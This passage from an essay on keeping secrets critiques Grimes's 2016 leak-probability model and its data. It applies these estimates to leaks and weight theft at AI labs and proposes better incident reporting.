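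An average over the whole project also doesn't show where the serious losses occurred. Wellerstein puts the contractors' staff at Los Alamos and its related sites at a couple of thousand at most. Even if including soldiers doubled that number, four spies would be one in a thousand, a far higher rate than among the construction crews. Similarly, a frontier lab's overall leak rate would depend heavily on whether the headcount included the sales department.

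### Grimes's model

In the widely publicized paper *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Grimes, a physicist working on cancer research at Oxford, tried to calculate how long a secret can last. He wanted to show that enormous hoaxes, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon be exposed.

Suppose that *N* people know a secret, and each has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes used the chance that at least one of them talks as the yearly rate of exposure, φ:

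φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is then:

*L* = 1 − e^(−φ*t*)

He estimated *p* from three real scandals by assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Implied chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
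| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unreliable forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest figure, about four in a million, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For a staff of 5,000, his formula gives about a 2 per cent chance of exposure in one year. For 100,000 people over three years, roughly the scale of the Manhattan Project, it gives 63 per cent.

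The second result should be about 71 per cent. *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on the Dutch sceptics' site Kloptdatwel, explains why in a footnote. The exponent should contain the expected number of leaks, *Npt*, but Grimes used the yearly chance of at least one leak, which can't exceed 1 however many people know. For small groups the two are almost equal, so the 2 per cent doesn't change. For 100,000 people, the expected number is 0.41 leaks a year, but the chance of at least one is 0.34.

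Readers found a more embarrassing mistake within days. Grimes had also modelled secrets whose keepers gradually die. In his graph, the chance that such a secret had already come out rose and then fell. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's site, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. In March, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equation. The error didn't affect his main results, which assumed a constant number of people.

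### How much weight can the number bear?

The data matter more than the arithmetic. There are only three cases, and one of them gives a rate 60 times as high as the others. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes had no examples of secrets that were kept, and that his headcounts were guesswork. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire workforce, although perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about the programme. The journal's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

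These two problems push the estimate in opposite directions. Studying only exposed secrets makes people look more talkative than they are, while counting staff who knew nothing makes them look more discreet. Grimes acknowledged both and thought his generous headcounts more than made up for the biased sample. He may be right, but nobody can check this without knowing how many secrets have been kept.

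The model can give almost any result, depending on who is counted as knowing the secret. If only the roughly 1 per cent of Manhattan Project workers who knew about the bomb, about 1,000 people, could have exposed it, the chance of exposure over three years drops from 71 per cent to about 1 per cent. But it would be inconsistent to count only those workers while counting the NSA's whole staff. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the chance of exposure per person becomes a hundred times as high, and the Manhattan Project figure returns to 71 per cent.

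Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that the three scandals don't fit the model well. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly secret in the way PRISM was. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's point that the people who exposed the scandals were not conspirators, though he accepts that they worked inside the institutions. A leak also doesn't necessarily end a secret, because people may not believe it. The 1944 Cleveland newspaper column about Los Alamos revealed a good deal, but not that the site was making an atomic bomb.

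The model also assumes that each person's chance of talking stays the same from week to week, which is a poor description of an AI lab. By Grimes's figure, the chance of any leak from OpenAI's 770 employees in the week after the board fired Sam Altman was about one in 16,000, yet reporters had several stories by the weekend. People suddenly had a reason to talk, and each story made the next one easier to justify. Grimes was modelling people determined to hide something, so the mismatch mostly shows that his model shouldn't be applied to office politics.

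The wartime rate of 0.6 per cent and Grimes's four in a million measure different things, so the nearly 1,500-fold gap between them doesn't show that bomb workers were that much more careless than NSA staff. The wartime figure counts every case investigators found of classified information reaching the wrong person, however trivial, while Grimes's covers only leaks that expose the whole secret. A clerk who told his wife the name of a plant would count only towards the wartime figure.

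Neither rate includes Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union. The investigators hadn't caught him when they made their tally, and Grimes's model treats a secret as kept until the public learns it, even if a foreign government already has it. A lab worried about a foreign state copying its weights would learn almost nothing from either rate.

### Better evidence

New state laws could provide some of the missing data because they require large AI developers to report some incidents. But California's law covers stolen weights only if someone is hurt. None of the lab leaks in the preceding sections clearly meets that test, not even those of Llama and miqu, whose weights did get out. The state also keeps individual reports confidential, and the yearly summaries it must publish from 2027 will contain only anonymised totals. Those totals would still help in counting leaks,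 but a zero would mean only that no lab had reported a theft that hurt someone.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical safety incidents. The version legislators passed in June 2025 went further than California's law on theft, covering stolen weights whenever the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law.

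A better rule would require a lab to report any confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights to the government in confidence, and the report would be published a few years later. Labs would object that even a delayed announcement could help the thief or frighten customers. But early reporting would let the government warn other labs, and a five-year delay would still be far shorter than the one in Seborer's case.

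Labs could also publish the number of cases their security staff investigated, sorted by type and without the details, as the Manhattan Project's historians eventually did. To make the numbers comparable, labs would need to agree on what counts as a case and publish how many people had access to the information. Labs that control access to their most sensitive projects should already know roughly how many people that is. Diligent investigation could make a lab look worse than one that never checks, as it makes the Manhattan Project look worse now, so readers would also need to know how thoroughly each lab investigates.

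Outsiders could fill part of the gap, starting with secrets that eventually become public. A researcher could list every major model released since 2023 and check whether its name, abilities or launch date had appeared in the press beforehand. The list would include launches that didn't leak, the kind of case missing from Grimes's sample. It would measure only how well labs keep their plans from the press, but it wouldn't rely on anyone admitting to a leak.

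None of this would reveal a theft the lab had missed. Poor records can also hide the size of a known theft, as the CIA found with Vault 7. To find out in 2040 what someone copied in 2026, a lab needs to be keeping the logs now.
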